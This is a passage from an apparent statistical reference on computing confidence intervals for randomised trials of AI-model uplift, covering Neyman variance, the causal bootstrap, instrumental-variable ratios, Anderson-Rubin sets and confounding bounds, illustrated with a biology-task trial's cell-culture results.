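When the outcome is success or failure, however, a success rate of 34% implies a variance of about 0.34 × 0.66, whether the successes come from luck or lasting ability. A simulation that redraws people's results independently but preserves the success rate in each condition cannot raise the variance above Neyman's, so at best it is a slower way to compute the Neyman variance. If the simulation changes the success rates, it has added the model's benefit to outcomes that already included it, and the interval may be centred in the wrong place.

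To simulate new luck correctly, the analyst would first have to remove the old luck from each outcome, leaving only that participant's average. One result per person is not enough, because someone who succeeded in their only attempt might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten.

### What repeated sessions or tasks would reveal

Several results from the same person can help to separate lasting differences from luck. Suppose that 100 people with access each complete four separate tasks of equal difficulty. The variance between one person's four scores estimates C1², the chance variance of a single score. The variance between people's four-task averages is larger than M1², because some luck remains in an average of only four scores. The analyst can correct for this:

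M1² = variance of people's averages − C1²/4

If people's averages have a variance of 0.40 and the variance within people is 0.80, then M1² is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. A single score therefore has a total variance of 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00, and 80% of that is due to luck.

The analyst could then base the causal variance on lasting differences alone. Suppose the control arm has another 100 people, who all get the same score on every task. Their personal averages don't vary, so M01² must equal M1², which is 0.20. For the effect on one task, the correct variance is 1.00/100 − 0.20/200 = 0.009, and the standard error is 0.095. The ordinary causal variance would give a standard error of 0.071 and coverage of 86%, while the Neyman standard error of 0.100 would be slightly too large (calculated for this reference). The reduction from the Neyman standard error is small because most of the variation here is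 luck. The analyst could justify a larger reduction if repeated tasks showed that people's results were very stable.

Repeats within one arm usually do not reveal M01² exactly. They show how personal averages are distributed in each condition, but not how each person's average with access relates to their average without it. The analyst would still need rank-matched pairing, this time applied to estimates of the personal averages. Researchers would have to observe a person in both conditions to learn that person's own effect. Gelman and Mikhaeil caution that this also requires strong assumptions about whether effects carry over from one condition to the next, a serious concern when a chatbot may teach people a lasting skill.

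In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten participants alternated between the two conditions and completed many tasks over two months, so their answers could be used to roughly estimate how much one person's results vary. But the tasks varied in difficulty, so the analyst would have to separate the effect of difficulty from luck, and ten people are too few to show much about lasting differences between people.

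The trial by Hong and colleagues has many more sessions per person but fewer separate results. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, because people learn from their mistakes. The logs could still show how much each person's use changed from day to day. Much of this variation would even out over the trial. If someone averaged 23 prompts a day with a standard deviation of 23, and each day was independent, their total over 37 days would average about 850, with a standard deviation of about 140 (calculated for this reference).

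Day-to-day records could also make luck look like a lasting trait. If one useless early answer put someone off the chatbot for good, their use would look steady in the logs, and the analysis above would count it as a stable personal difference. Repeated sessions within one trial therefore tend to underestimate how much people's use would change if the whole trial started again. An analyst who relied on them could still subtract too much, so the Neyman variance is safer unless the repeated tasks are separate enough that early luck does not carry over.

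## Computing an interval for the effect of using the model

The effect of access is an average over everyone in the trial, including people who ignored the model. To estimate the effect of using the model among people who used it because they had access, the analyst divides the effect of access by the difference in uptake between arms. This division relies on two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. It also widens the interval and can make it infinitely wide.

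### Why the division works

Participants fall into four types, according to what they would do in each arm.

| Type | Uses the model with access | Uses it without access | Contribution to the effect of access | Contribution to the uptake difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | yes | no | share × effect of use | share |
| Never-taker | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Always-taker | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
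| Defier | no | yes | −share × effect of use | −share |

The zeros in the outcome column depend on an assumption called exclusion, which says that access affects outcomes only by changing recorded use. The other assumption, monotonicity, says that access makes nobody use the model less, so there are no defiers. If both hold, only compliers contribute:

effect of access = share of compliers × effect of use among compliers

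uptake difference = share of compliers

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the effect of use among compliers.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, success in cell culture was 13.6 points higher with access, and 5.3% of the control arm reported using AI. Uptake in the access arm depends on who counts as a user. If uptake is 95%, the estimated effect of use is 13.6 ÷ (0.95 − 0.053), or about 15 points. The estimate rises to 18 points if uptake is 80%, and to 30 points if it is 50% (calculated for this reference). Uptake would be about 50% if an analyst counted only people above the median number of tokens as users.

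For trials that randomise within groups, *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) recommends averaging the effect of access over the groups, averaging the uptake difference over the groups, and then dividing the first average by the second. Suppose a morning and an afternoon group are the same size. Access adds 3 points in the morning, where the uptake difference is 30 percentage points, and 27 points in the afternoon, where it is 90. The correct answer is 15 ÷ 0.60 = 25 points. Averaging the groups' separate ratios, 10 and 30 points, would give 20, which is too low because three quarters of the compliers are in the afternoon group.

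A standard regression that adjusts for group can also miss this target if the share of people with access differs between groups. Słoczyński and colleagues show this with data from Oregon's public health insurance lottery. Among 58 people in three-person households, the estimated effect of insurance on outpatient visits was 4.0 with the recommended method and 2.8 with the standard regression. In the full sample of over 23,000 people, both methods gave 1.0.

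### Does access work only through recorded use?

Exclusion can fail because of how the analyst defines use, as when people below a token threshold gain from a few prompts. Any effect of access on people whose recorded use does not change adds this error to the estimate:

error = (share of those people × effect of access on them) ÷ uptake difference

In the earlier example with a threshold of 20 prompts, the error was 0.30 × 20 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points, which doubled the estimate. In their work on schooling, Angrist and Imbens warned that recoding an amount as yes or no can cause this problem.

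People with chatbots searched the web less in the Active Site trial, and whether this violates exclusion depends on the reason. If someone asks a chatbot a question instead of searching for the answer, the lost search is a consequence of using the model. Exclusion still holds, and the ratio measures the effect of using the chatbot in place of some searching. But if a participant puts off searching because a chatbot is available and then never opens it, access has affected the outcome of a non-user, which violates exclusion.

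Only two people in the access arm never opened the chatbots, so nearly all the displaced searching came from people who had used them at least once. Displaced searching therefore causes little error if one prompt is enough to count someone as a user. If the threshold is the median, half the people with access count as non-users, and their displaced searching violates exclusion. The resulting error could be negative, while the error from the few useful prompts they sent is probably positive. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

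Morale can also violate the exclusion restriction. People who learn that they are in the control arm may lose interest, or try harder to prove that they can manage without the model. The four-hour course on using AI is less of a concern in the Active Site trial, because both arms took it before random assignment.

### Could access make anyone use the model less?

A defier could appear in the data, though the behaviour sounds implausible. Someone in the control arm might secretly use a favourite chatbot on their phone at home. If given access, the same person might dislike the supplied chatbots or the logging and still use their phone at home, where the researchers' logs would miss it. The survey would record this person as a user in the control arm, but the logs would record them as a non-user in the access arm.

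When some participants are defiers, the ratio is a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and defiers. Suppose 30% of participants are compliers who gain 10 points from the model and 10% are defiers who gain 40. The effect of access is 0.30 × 10 − 0.10 × 40 = −1 point, and the uptake difference is 20 percentage points. The ratio is therefore −1 / 0.20 = −5 points, even though the model helps everyone who uses it.

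de Chaisemartin (2017) shows that the ratio can still have a causal meaning under a weaker condition. It is enough that some of the compliers match the defiers in number and in average effect, because the two groups then cancel. Suppose 50% of participants are compliers with an average gain of 20 points, and 5% are defiers with an average gain of 60. The ratio is (10 − 3) ÷ 0.45 = 15.6 points. If a tenth of the compliers also gain 60 points on average, then 15.6 is exactly the average gain of the other nine tenths. The condition fails in the example with a ratio of −5, unless some of the remaining compliers are harmed.

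The records also limit the possible share of defiers. Every defier would use the model in the control arm and not in the access arm, so their share cannot exceed the share of users in the control arm or the share of non-users in the access arm. If use means at least one token, 2 of the 77 people with access were non-users, so at most about 3% of participants are defiers, apart from chance differences between the arms. A higher threshold counts more people as non-users and weakens this limit.

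### Can the data reveal a violation?

*Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) explains that exclusion and monotonicity together imply inequalities an analyst can check. Non-users in the access arm are all never-takers, while non-users in the control arm include both never-takers and compliers. The share of participants who did not use the model and failed should therefore be no higher in the access arm than in the control arm, and so should the share who did not use it and succeeded. The share who used the model and failed and the share who used it and succeeded should each be no lower in the access arm.

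A trial can satisfy these inequalities and still violate the assumptions badly. If every group in the invented trial with a threshold of 20 prompts would succeed 22% of the time unaided, 21.4% of people in the access arm are non-users who succeed and 48.6% are non-users who fail, compared with 22% and 78% in the control arm. The trial passes every check, although the estimate is twice the true effect (calculated for this reference).

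*Testing the LATE Consequence that Only Compliers Move* (Sood, 2025) proposes a test that compares the full distributions of outcomes. In one set of simulations with 2,000 people, 30% were compliers with an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations, and access also added 0.2 to everyone else's outcomes. This violation would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.97 (calculated for this reference), but the test detected it in only 10% of runs. It detected a 5% share of defiers in 14% of runs.

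The test also has a more basic flaw. When nobody in the control arm uses the model, Sood's formula treats that arm's outcomes as the ones compliers would have without access. This is correct only if compliers and never-takers would do equally well unaided. If compliers would succeed 30% of the time unaided and never-takers 10%, a large enough trial would fail the test even if both assumptions held (derived for this reference). Sood's simulations gave every type the same distribution of unaided outcomes, so they could not reveal the problem. An uplift trial is likely to include users and non-users of different ability, so analysts should not rely on this test. They will learn more by asking how access could have affected the people they count as non-users.

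### What remains if exclusion fails

An analyst who doubts exclusion can report a range of estimates. Suppose access changes the average outcome by up to 3 points in either direction other than through recorded use. The effect of use among compliers is then between (13.6 − 3) and (13.6 + 3), each divided by the uptake difference.

Even without any limit on these other effects, the data bound the total effect of access on compliers, through use or any other route. Users in the access arm include both compliers and always-takers, and non-users in the control arm include both compliers and never-takers. The analyst finds the upper bound by assuming that the always-takers and never-takers had the results that make the compliers' gain as large as possible, and the lower bound by assuming the results that make it as small as possible.

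The table gives both ranges for cell culture, in points (calculated for this reference). The calculations do not account for chance, and they assume that there are no defiers and that users and non-users in the same arm succeeded equally often.

| Assumed uptake with access | Estimate if exclusion holds | Other effects of up to 3 points | No limit on other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 12 to 18 | 9 to 20 |
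| 80% | 18 | 14 to 22 | −3 to 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 24 to 37 | −35 to 72 |

At 50% uptake, the data alone say very little about compliers, so the estimate of 30 points depends almost entirely on exclusion.

*Identification and Inference on Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization and Imperfect Compliance* (Bugni, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also derives bounds on the effect of use for all participants, including those who would never open the model by choice. The method applies to outcomes with known limits, such as 0 and 1, and gives each unseen result its lowest possible value and then its highest. For cell culture with 80% uptake, the bounds run from −3 to 23 points (calculated for this reference). They don't assume that compliers resemble everyone else, but they still require the exclusion assumption.

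### When use is an amount

When use is a number of prompts, the ratio is the weighted average of gains introduced earlier:

ratio = Σ (weight of prompt j × average gain from prompt j)

The gain from prompt j is an average over the people who would send at least j prompts with access but fewer than j without it. The weight of prompt j is the share of participants in that group, divided by the sum of these shares over all values of j. Under monotonicity, access lowers nobody's use, so the analyst can estimate each share by comparing how many people in each arm reached j prompts.

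In the invented trial, 60% of people with access reached each of the first 10 prompts and 30% reached each of the next 40. The shares add up to 10 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.30 = 18. The first 10 prompts therefore have a third of the total weight, and the next 40 have two thirds. If only the first 10 help, adding 2 points each, the ratio is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 points per prompt, as before.

A few very heavy users can dominate this average. Suppose one of the 100 people with access had sent 2,000 prompts instead of 50 and got the same result. Average use would rise from 18 prompts to 37.5, and the estimate would fall from 0.67 to 0.32 points per prompt. This is a serious concern for token counts as uneven as Active Site's. Plotting the weights would show how much of the estimate comes from amounts of use that hardly anyone reached.

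### Low uptake and sample size

Halving the share of compliers halves the effect of access and roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The next table shows how many people per arm are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of access with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The figures were calculated for this reference, assuming that using the model raises a complier's chance of success by 20 points and that 55% of people would succeed without access.

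| Uptake difference | Effect of access | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 20 points | 86 |
| 80 points | 16 points | 140 |
| 50 points | 10 points | 373 |
| 25 points | 5 points | 1,531 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 9,666 |

A trial the size of Active Site's is therefore slightly too small for this purpose, even if everyone with access uses the model and nobody in the control arm does. Encouraging people to try the model may be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more participants, but it also changes who the compliers are.

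### The normal approximation

The simplest interval for the ratio assumes the estimate follows a bell curve. Zhong, Johansson and Zhang (2023), in *Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects*, derive it for the compliers in the trial itself, treating use and outcomes as fixed and only the assignment as random. The analyst computes the ratio, b, and then an adjusted outcome, Y − bD, for each person. To get the standard error of the ratio, the analyst finds the Neyman standard error of the difference in adjusted outcome between the arms and divides it by the uptake difference.

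With 80% uptake in the cell culture example, b is 0.18 and the adjusted outcome has a standard error of 7.9 points. Dividing that error by 0.747 gives 10.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 38.8 points. Zhong and colleagues prove that the formula gives the same interval as the usual method for people drawn at random from a large population.

The uptake difference in the ratio's denominator is an estimate. When it could plausibly be close to zero, the ratio no longer follows a normal distribution, and the interval's coverage may be poor even in a fairly large trial.

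### The ordinary bootstrap

An analyst can instead resample participants with replacement within each arm, keeping each person's use and outcome together. Each resample gives a new effect of access, uptake difference and their ratio. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios are the limits of the 95% interval.

This works well when uptake is high. Suppose instead that only 8 of the 77 people with access had used the chatbots, compared with 4 of the 76 in the control arm. The uptake difference would then be zero or negative in one in seven resamples (calculated for this reference). If a resample had six users in each arm, the slightly different arm sizes would give an uptake difference of −0.1 points. Dividing by that difference would turn a 13.6-point effect of access into an effect of use of about −13,000 points. The percentile interval would still have a finite width and may look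 reasonable, but its coverage would not be guaranteed.

### Anderson-Rubin sets

A method based on a test by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin avoids dividing by the uptake difference. The analyst tests many candidate values of the effect of use separately and keeps those that the test does not reject.

To test a candidate effect b, the analyst subtracts b from each user's outcome, which gives Y − bD, and compares the average of this adjusted outcome in the two arms. If b is the true effect of use among compliers and both assumptions hold, access has no average effect on the adjusted outcome.

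In the cell culture example with 50% uptake, the analyst tests an effect of 60 points. The adjusted average is 68.8 − 0.50 × 60 = 38.8 with access and 55.3 − 0.053 × 60 = 52.1 without. The difference of −13.3 points is 1.5 standard errors from zero, so 60 stays in the set. For an effect of 75 points, the difference is −20.0 points, or 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the analyst rejects it.

The table, calculated for this reference, compares this method with the normal approximation for cell culture. The calculations use a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors and assume, as before, that users and non-users in the same arm succeeded equally often.

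| Assumed uptake with access | Estimate (points) | Normal approximation | Anderson-Rubin set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.1 | −2.0 to 32.2 | −2.0 to 32.4 |
| 80% | 18.2 | −2.5 to 38.8 | −2.4 to 39.4 |
| 50% | 30.3 | −4.9 to 65.6 | −4.0 to 69.6 |

The ordinary bootstrap would give nearly the same limits as the Anderson-Rubin method here. If the resampled uptake difference is positive, the resampled ratio is below b exactly when the resampled difference in Y − bD is negative, so the two methods make almost the same comparison.

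Every Anderson-Rubin set in the table contains zero, whatever the uptake. When b is zero, Y − bD equals Y, so testing b = 0 is the same as the ordinary test for an effect of access. If a trial shows no clear effect of access, dividing by uptake therefore cannot produce evidence that using the model helps.

CRAN's *Doubly robust estimation of the LATE and LATT with drlate* describes an R package that offers a bootstrap and Fieller sets, which in this setting are the same as Anderson-Rubin sets with a fixed cut-off.

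### Finding the cut-off by redrawing the assignment

The cut-off of 1.96 again relies on a bell curve. Aronow, Chang and Lopatto (2024), in *Randomization-Based Confidence Sets for the Local Average Treatment Effect*, replace it with one that comes from the random assignment:

1. Choose a candidate effect b and compute Y − bD for each participant.
2. Find the difference between the arms in the average of Y − bD, and divide it by its standard error.
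3. Hold each person's value of Y − bD fixed, redraw the assignment many times, and repeat step 2 for each redraw.
4. Keep b if the original result, ignoring its sign, is no larger than the 95th percentile of the redrawn results, also ignoring their signs.
5. Repeat for other values of b.

If use has the same effect on everyone, subtracting the true effect from each user's outcome leaves the outcome the person would have had without using the model. This value doesn't depend on which arm the person is assigned to, so step 3 reproduces exactly the results other assignments would have given. The set then has at least 95% coverage in a trial of any size.

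The main theorem of Aronow, Chang and Lopatto allows the effect to differ between people. As the trial grows, the lowest coverage among all trials that meet their conditions is at least 95% in the limit. These include trials in which access barely raises use, so researchers don't first have to show that it raised use substantially. The guarantee requires dividing by the standard error in step 2. An earlier version of the method, by Guido Imbens and Paul Rosenbaum, lacked that step and was generally valid only when the effect was the same for everyone.

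A constant effect on success or failure can only be 0, 100 or −100 percentage points, so in practice the exact guarantee covers the case where using the model makes no difference to anyone. The guarantee is still useful when successes are rare. In the earlier example where three people would succeed in either arm, the causal bootstrap had 75% coverage, but this method would wrongly reject an effect of zero at most 5% of the time.

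For other values of b, rare successes remain a problem. The theorem requires complete randomisation, exclusion, monotonicity and yes-or-no use. It also requires that the average fourth power of the adjusted outcomes not be too large relative to their variance, which rules out very sparse data. For outcomes with access, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is about 17 times the squared variance in Active Site's core sequence, but less than twice in cell culture (calculated for this reference). So the large-sample guarantee is much more convincing for cell culture.

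### Why the set can be unbounded or in pieces

When b is very large, Y − bD depends almost entirely on use of the model, so the test effectively compares uptake in the two arms. If the difference in uptake is not statistically significant, the test cannot reject very large effects in either direction. With a cut-off of 1.96, the confidence set is finite only if the uptake difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with 5.3% use in the control arm, this requires uptake of about 15% in the access arm (calculated for this reference).

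The example with 8 users and 4 users falls short of that. The estimated effect of use is 265 points, which is impossible for a success rate, and the normal approximation gives an interval from −267 to 797 points. The Anderson-Rubin set contains every value below −258 and every value above −43. It excludes the values in between because a moderately harmful effect is hard to reconcile with higher success in the access arm, whereas a very large effect in either direction is compatible with almost any result when uptake is so uncertain. Since the true effect must be between −100 and 100 points, the useful part of the set runs from −43 to 100. If the success rates in the two arms had also been equal, the set would have contained every possible value.

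A confidence set can also have gaps when the cut-off comes from redrawing the assignment. Each value of b has its own cut-off, and in a small trial the cut-off may change abruptly from one value to the next, so the test can reject one value and accept its neighbours on both sides. An analyst who wants a single interval can report the shortest one that contains the whole set, which may be wider than necessary but has at least the same coverage.

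Zhong and colleagues find such sets inconvenient and prefer finite intervals. In their simulations, a Bayesian model was more stable than the ratio and gave the shortest typical interval, and it improved most when compliers were few. Some of that precision comes from the model's assumptions about outcomes and types. If access might not have changed anyone's use, the data alone place no limit on the effect of use, and a method that always returns a short interval cannot have 95% coverage in every such trial.

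### Redrawing access, use and outcome together

In the six-person trial, only participants 2 and 6 would ignore the model if they had access. The original draw gave access to participants 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the 33-point effect of access by the difference in uptake, 67 percentage points, gives 50 points, which is the true effect of using the model.

Suppose a redraw gives access to 1, 2 and 6 instead. Participant 3 moves to the control arm, so that person no longer uses the model and has the outcome without access, which is still a success. Participant 6 gains access but ignores the model and still fails. The new arm determines both use and outcome. The uptake difference is now 33 points, the effect of access is −33 points and the ratio is −100 points. The table covers all 20 draws (calculated for this reference).

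| Uptake difference (points) | Effect of access (points) | Ratio (points) | Number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −33 | −100 | 2 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 67 | 33 | 50 | 8 |
| 67 | 67 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 67 | 67 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

The estimated effect of access and the estimated uptake difference are both correct on average, but their ratio averages 37 points when the true effect is 50. This bias shrinks as the trial grows, as long as uptake is not too weak. A method that redrew the outcomes but kept the uptake difference fixed at 67 points would miss part of the variation in the ratio.

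In a real trial, the analyst does not know what each person would have done in the other arm. *More Powerful Multiple Testing in Randomized Experiments with Non-Compliance* (2016) assumes that the treatment has no effect on anyone, which fills in every unseen outcome. It then fills in the missing types many times and redraws the assignment for each completed table. This procedure can test whether the model has any effect, but an interval also requires tests of other values of the effect.

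In their 2021 paper, Imbens and Menzel list imperfect compliance among the designs they consider. In their 2018 draft, they say only that the method can be generalised to such trials by using the random assignment to identify effects on compliers. One way to do this is to combine the causal bootstrap with the Anderson-Rubin approach, a procedure derived for this reference and not taken from their paper. For each candidate b, the analyst treats Y − bD as the outcome, applies rank-matched pairing to it, and computes a causal bootstrap interval for the effect of access on that outcome. The candidate stays in the confidence set if the interval contains zero.

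Each person has one fixed value of Y − bD with access and another without, so the original theorem applies. At the true b, access has an average effect of zero on Y − bD, and in a large trial the interval for that effect contains zero at least 95% of the time. The analyst combines use and outcome into Y − bD before filling in the missing values. Filling in use and outcome separately could produce an impossible participant, such as a never-taker whose result improves with access.

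Aronow, Chang and Lopatto's procedure fills in the unseen values by assuming that each person's Y − bD would be the same in either arm, while the causal bootstrap estimates them from people in the other arm. *Sharp variance estimator and causal bootstrap in stratified randomized experiments* (2024) draws the same distinction between the causal bootstrap and Fisher's test. It also extends the causal bootstrap to trials that randomise within groups.

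Rank-matched pairing can narrow the interval only under the assumption that some compliers gain more than others. For cell culture with 80% uptake, it would make the standard error about 6% smaller than the normal approximation does (calculated for this reference). As with the effect of access, the reduction is justified only if those differences between people would persist in a repeat of the trial. The Anderson-Rubin set with Neyman standard errors does not need that assumption, so it is the better default.

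## Why recorded use cannot be resampled as though it had been assigned

The causal bootstrap redraws access because researchers assigned access at random. They did not assign use at random, and users and non-users may differ in ability or motivation, as in the earlier examples. An analyst with detailed logs could easily compare users with non-users in the access arm, estimate each person's probability of using the model, and redraw use many times to get an interval, but this would treat use as though it had been randomly assigned.

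### An example in which the model does nothing

Suppose 100 people have access to a model that makes no difference to anyone's result. The motivated half succeed 60% of the time and use the model 90% of the time. The other half succeed 20% of the time and use it 30% of the time.

| Group | Users | Users who succeed | Non-users | Non-users who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 45 | 27 | 5 | 3 |
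| Less motivated | 15 | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Everyone | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

Users succeed twice as often as non-users. The usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 43 percentage points, which excludes the true effect of zero. Three quarters of the users are motivated, compared with one in eight of the non-users, so the comparison mostly measures motivation.

The causal bootstrap does not remove the error. If the analyst treats the 60 users as a random draw from the 100, rank-matched pairing produces a table with 25 people who would succeed either way, 25 who would succeed only by using the model, and 50 who would fail either way. This table has an effect of 25 points built in, so the redrawn estimates centre on 25. The interval runs from about 9 to 41 points (calculated for this reference). It is narrower than the usual interval, so its lower end is even further from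 zero. The ordinary bootstrap also centres on 25. Both methods measure how much the estimate varies from one draw to the next, so neither can detect an error that is the same in every draw.

Recruiting more people makes the interval less likely to contain the true effect. The next table shows the typical interval at each sample size, and how often such an interval would contain the true effect if each repeat of the trial recruited new people from the same two groups (calculated for this reference, using the normal approximation).

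| People with access | Typical 95% interval (points) | Coverage of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 to 43 | 24% |
| 200 | 12 to 38 | 4% |
| 400 | 16 to 34 | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 19 to 31 | practically zero |

### Redrawing use from a known probability

There is a version of the causal bootstrap for treatments that researchers did not assign completely at random. The 2018 draft by Imbens and Menzel mentions the possibility in one sentence, and the 2021 paper sets out the method. It assumes that the analyst knows each person's probability of treatment given their measured traits, which statisticians call the propensity score. With use as the treatment, the steps are:

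1. Group people who have similar measured traits, or a similar score that summarises those traits.
2. Find each person's rank among people in the same group who made the same choice about using the model. Fill in the unseen outcome with the one at the same rank among people in the group who made the other choice.
3. Redraw use for each person independently, with that person's own probability, e.
4. Compute a weighted estimate from each redraw, and use the spread of these estimates to form the interval.

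The weighted estimate is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [D × Y/e − (1 − D) × Y/(1 − e)]

Here n is the number of people, D is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and Y is 1 for success. The division gives more weight to people whose choice was unusual for someone with their traits. A motivated non-user had only a 10% chance of not using the model, so each counts ten times.

In the example, the formula works if the analyst has measured motivation. The estimated success rate with use is (27/0.9 + 3/0.3)/100 = 40%. Without use it is (3/0.1 + 7/0.7)/100, which is also 40%, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The interval runs from about −38 to 38 points, twice the width of the misleading one (calculated for this reference). Much of the width comes from the five motivated non-users, because one more success among them would lower the estimate by 10 points. Comparing users with non-users within each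 half and averaging the two differences would narrow the interval to about −26 to 26 points.

One of Imbens and Menzel's two main assumptions is that no unmeasured trait affects both use and success. An analyst who had not measured motivation would give all 100 people a 60% probability of use. The formula would then return 50% − 25% = 25 points, the same wrong answer as the simple comparison.

The other assumption is that everyone has some chance of using the model and some chance of not using it. If all 50 motivated people had used it, the data could not show how motivated people do without it. Measuring more traits makes a hidden common cause less likely, but it can also make this second assumption less plausible, because if those traits predict use almost perfectly, few comparable people will have made different choices.

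The method also focuses on cases where the probability of treatment is known because researchers assigned treatment at random by a documented rule, such as giving access to 70% of applicants from one university and 40% from another. Nobody knows the probability that a given participant will open a chatbot. Imbens and Menzel say that their method can be extended to estimated probabilities, but even an accurate estimate based on measured traits would not account for unmeasured ones.

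In the Active Site trial, the second assumption fails badly if use means opening a chatbot at least once. The only non-users in that arm are the two people who withdrew within 48 hours. Of the 75 users, 53 (71%) succeeded at cell culture. Neither non-user did, but this gap shows only that people who left in the first two days did not finish a long task.

### How much confounding to allow

Confounding is the distortion that arises when something affects both treatment and outcome, as motivation does in the example. Brennan and colleagues, who use a computer search to find the worst case for the causal bootstrap, extend their method to treatments with a limited amount of it. They set a limit, δ, on how strongly a person's potential outcomes can be related to the treatment the person receives. With use as the treatment, the condition is

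| (probability of a choice, given the person's outcomes with and without use) ÷ (overall probability of that choice) − 1 | ≤ δ

The condition applies both to using the model and to not using it. In the example, non-users make up 40% of people overall but only 25% of those who would succeed. The ratio 0.25/0.40 is 0.625, which is 0.375 below 1, so δ has to be at least 0.375.

To allow for confounding, the analyst raises the search's limit on the gap between the filled-in and observed shares of successes to at least δ. With this looser limit, Brennan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the computed variance is at least as large as the true variance. For 100 people and a δ of 0.375, the bound is below zero whatever limit the analyst chooses, so it offers no assurance for a trial of this size (calculated for this reference, after correcting an apparent misprint in the formula).

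Even in a large trial, the theorem concerns the variance and does not correct the estimate. In the example, if each redraw picks 60 users at random from the 100, the search for the worst case within the limit finds the true table, in which using the model changes nobody's result. But the interval is still centred on the observed difference of 25 points and runs from about 5 to 45 (calculated for this reference), so it excludes the true effect of zero.

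A limit on confounding is more useful if the analyst applies it to the estimate itself. The next table shows the range in which the effect of use must lie for several values of δ, before allowing for chance (derived for this reference).

| δ | Permitted probability of use, given a person's potential outcomes | Effect of use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 56% to 64% | 19 to 30 |
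| 0.2 | 52% to 68% | 13 to 35 |
| 0.3 | 48% to 72% | 6 to 39 |
| 0.375 | 45% to 75% | 0 to 42 |

An analyst who chose 0.3 would wrongly conclude that the model helps. To defend a choice of δ, the analyst would have to argue, on grounds other than the data, that people who would succeed anyway are not much more likely to use the model than people who would fail.

Measured traits give some idea of how strongly an unmeasured trait might be related to success. In the Active Site trial, each additional standard deviation of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). An unmeasured trait such as persistence could easily matter as much. The reasoning score is also an imperfect control, because only 127 of the 153 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the study.

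### Heavy and light users in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues had almost no non-users to study, so they compared heavier users with lighter ones, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The odds ratio for cell culture given earlier, 1.39 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), is for an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session. Such an increase would raise the access arm's success rate from 69% to about 75%, with an interval from 61% to 86% (calculated for this reference). This does not prove that heavier use helps, but a large benefit remains possible.

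Selection could have biased this estimate in either direction. The estimate of 1.39 is too high if motivated people both sent more prompts and worked harder at the bench, and too low if people sent more prompts because their cells kept dying. Success could also have increased use. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so those who succeeded had another task to ask the chatbots about.

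The control arm gives a hint of how large the effect of motivation might be. Among people without chatbots, one standard deviation more YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success (0.99 to 2.67). The videos may have helped, or more diligent people may have both searched more and succeeded more often. If diligence explains that association, it could also explain all of the 1.39 for tokens.

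An analyst can show how much selection matters by assuming a limit on how far it distorts the estimate. If selection could have doubled or halved the odds ratio, the estimate of 1.39 would become a range from 0.70 to 2.78, and the interval would widen to 0.36–5.5 (calculated for this reference). Redrawing each person's token count would not account for this distortion, which arises because different kinds of people sent different numbers of prompts.

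A safer approach is to group participants by traits that researchers recorded before assignment. Access cannot change those traits, so an analyst can compare the two arms among people who were likely to become heavy users. Hong and colleagues did something similar with previous experience of AI models. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds ratio for access by 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16), so there is no sign that experienced users gained more. However, the trial collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, and by then a few days with or without a chatbot could have changed how people rated their own experience.

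### Restricting the analysis to good attenders

Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, limited to people who followed the protocol, which in practice meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. For cell culture, this lowered the one-sided P value from 0.059 to 0.025, below the trial's threshold of 0.05. Subtracting the per-protocol counts from the full-trial counts gives the counts for the people left out.

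| Participants | Success with access | Success without access | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 |
| Good attenders | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17.2 |
| Everyone else | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1.3 |

The 95% interval for the difference was −1.8 to 28.1 points and became 1.5 to 31.8. This change may be legitimate. If access did not affect who attended, the good attenders in the two arms are comparable. Most of those who attended less were likely to fail with or without chatbots, so including them dilutes the effect. If access made no difference to this 16%, the effect on the remaining 84% would be 13.6 ÷ 0.84 = 16 points, close to the observed 17.

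But people attended or stayed away after they knew which arm they were in, so access could have influenced their decision. Similar attendance in the two arms does not rule this out. Suppose each arm has 100 people, half of them motivated, with the same success rates as before, and the chatbot again has no effect on success. In the access arm, 20 less motivated people leave because the chatbot disappoints them. In the control arm, 20 motivated people leave because they resent not having one. Attendance is 80% in both arms, but among those who stay, 36 of 80 succeed with access (45%) and 28 of 80 without it (35%), a 10-point difference that the chatbot did not produce by helping anyone.

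A much smaller imbalance could account for the change in the Active Site result. Suppose access discouraged three people from attending regularly, and all three would have failed at cell culture if they had attended. Counting them in the access arm would change its result to 51 of 67 and raise the P value to about 0.07 (calculated for this reference).

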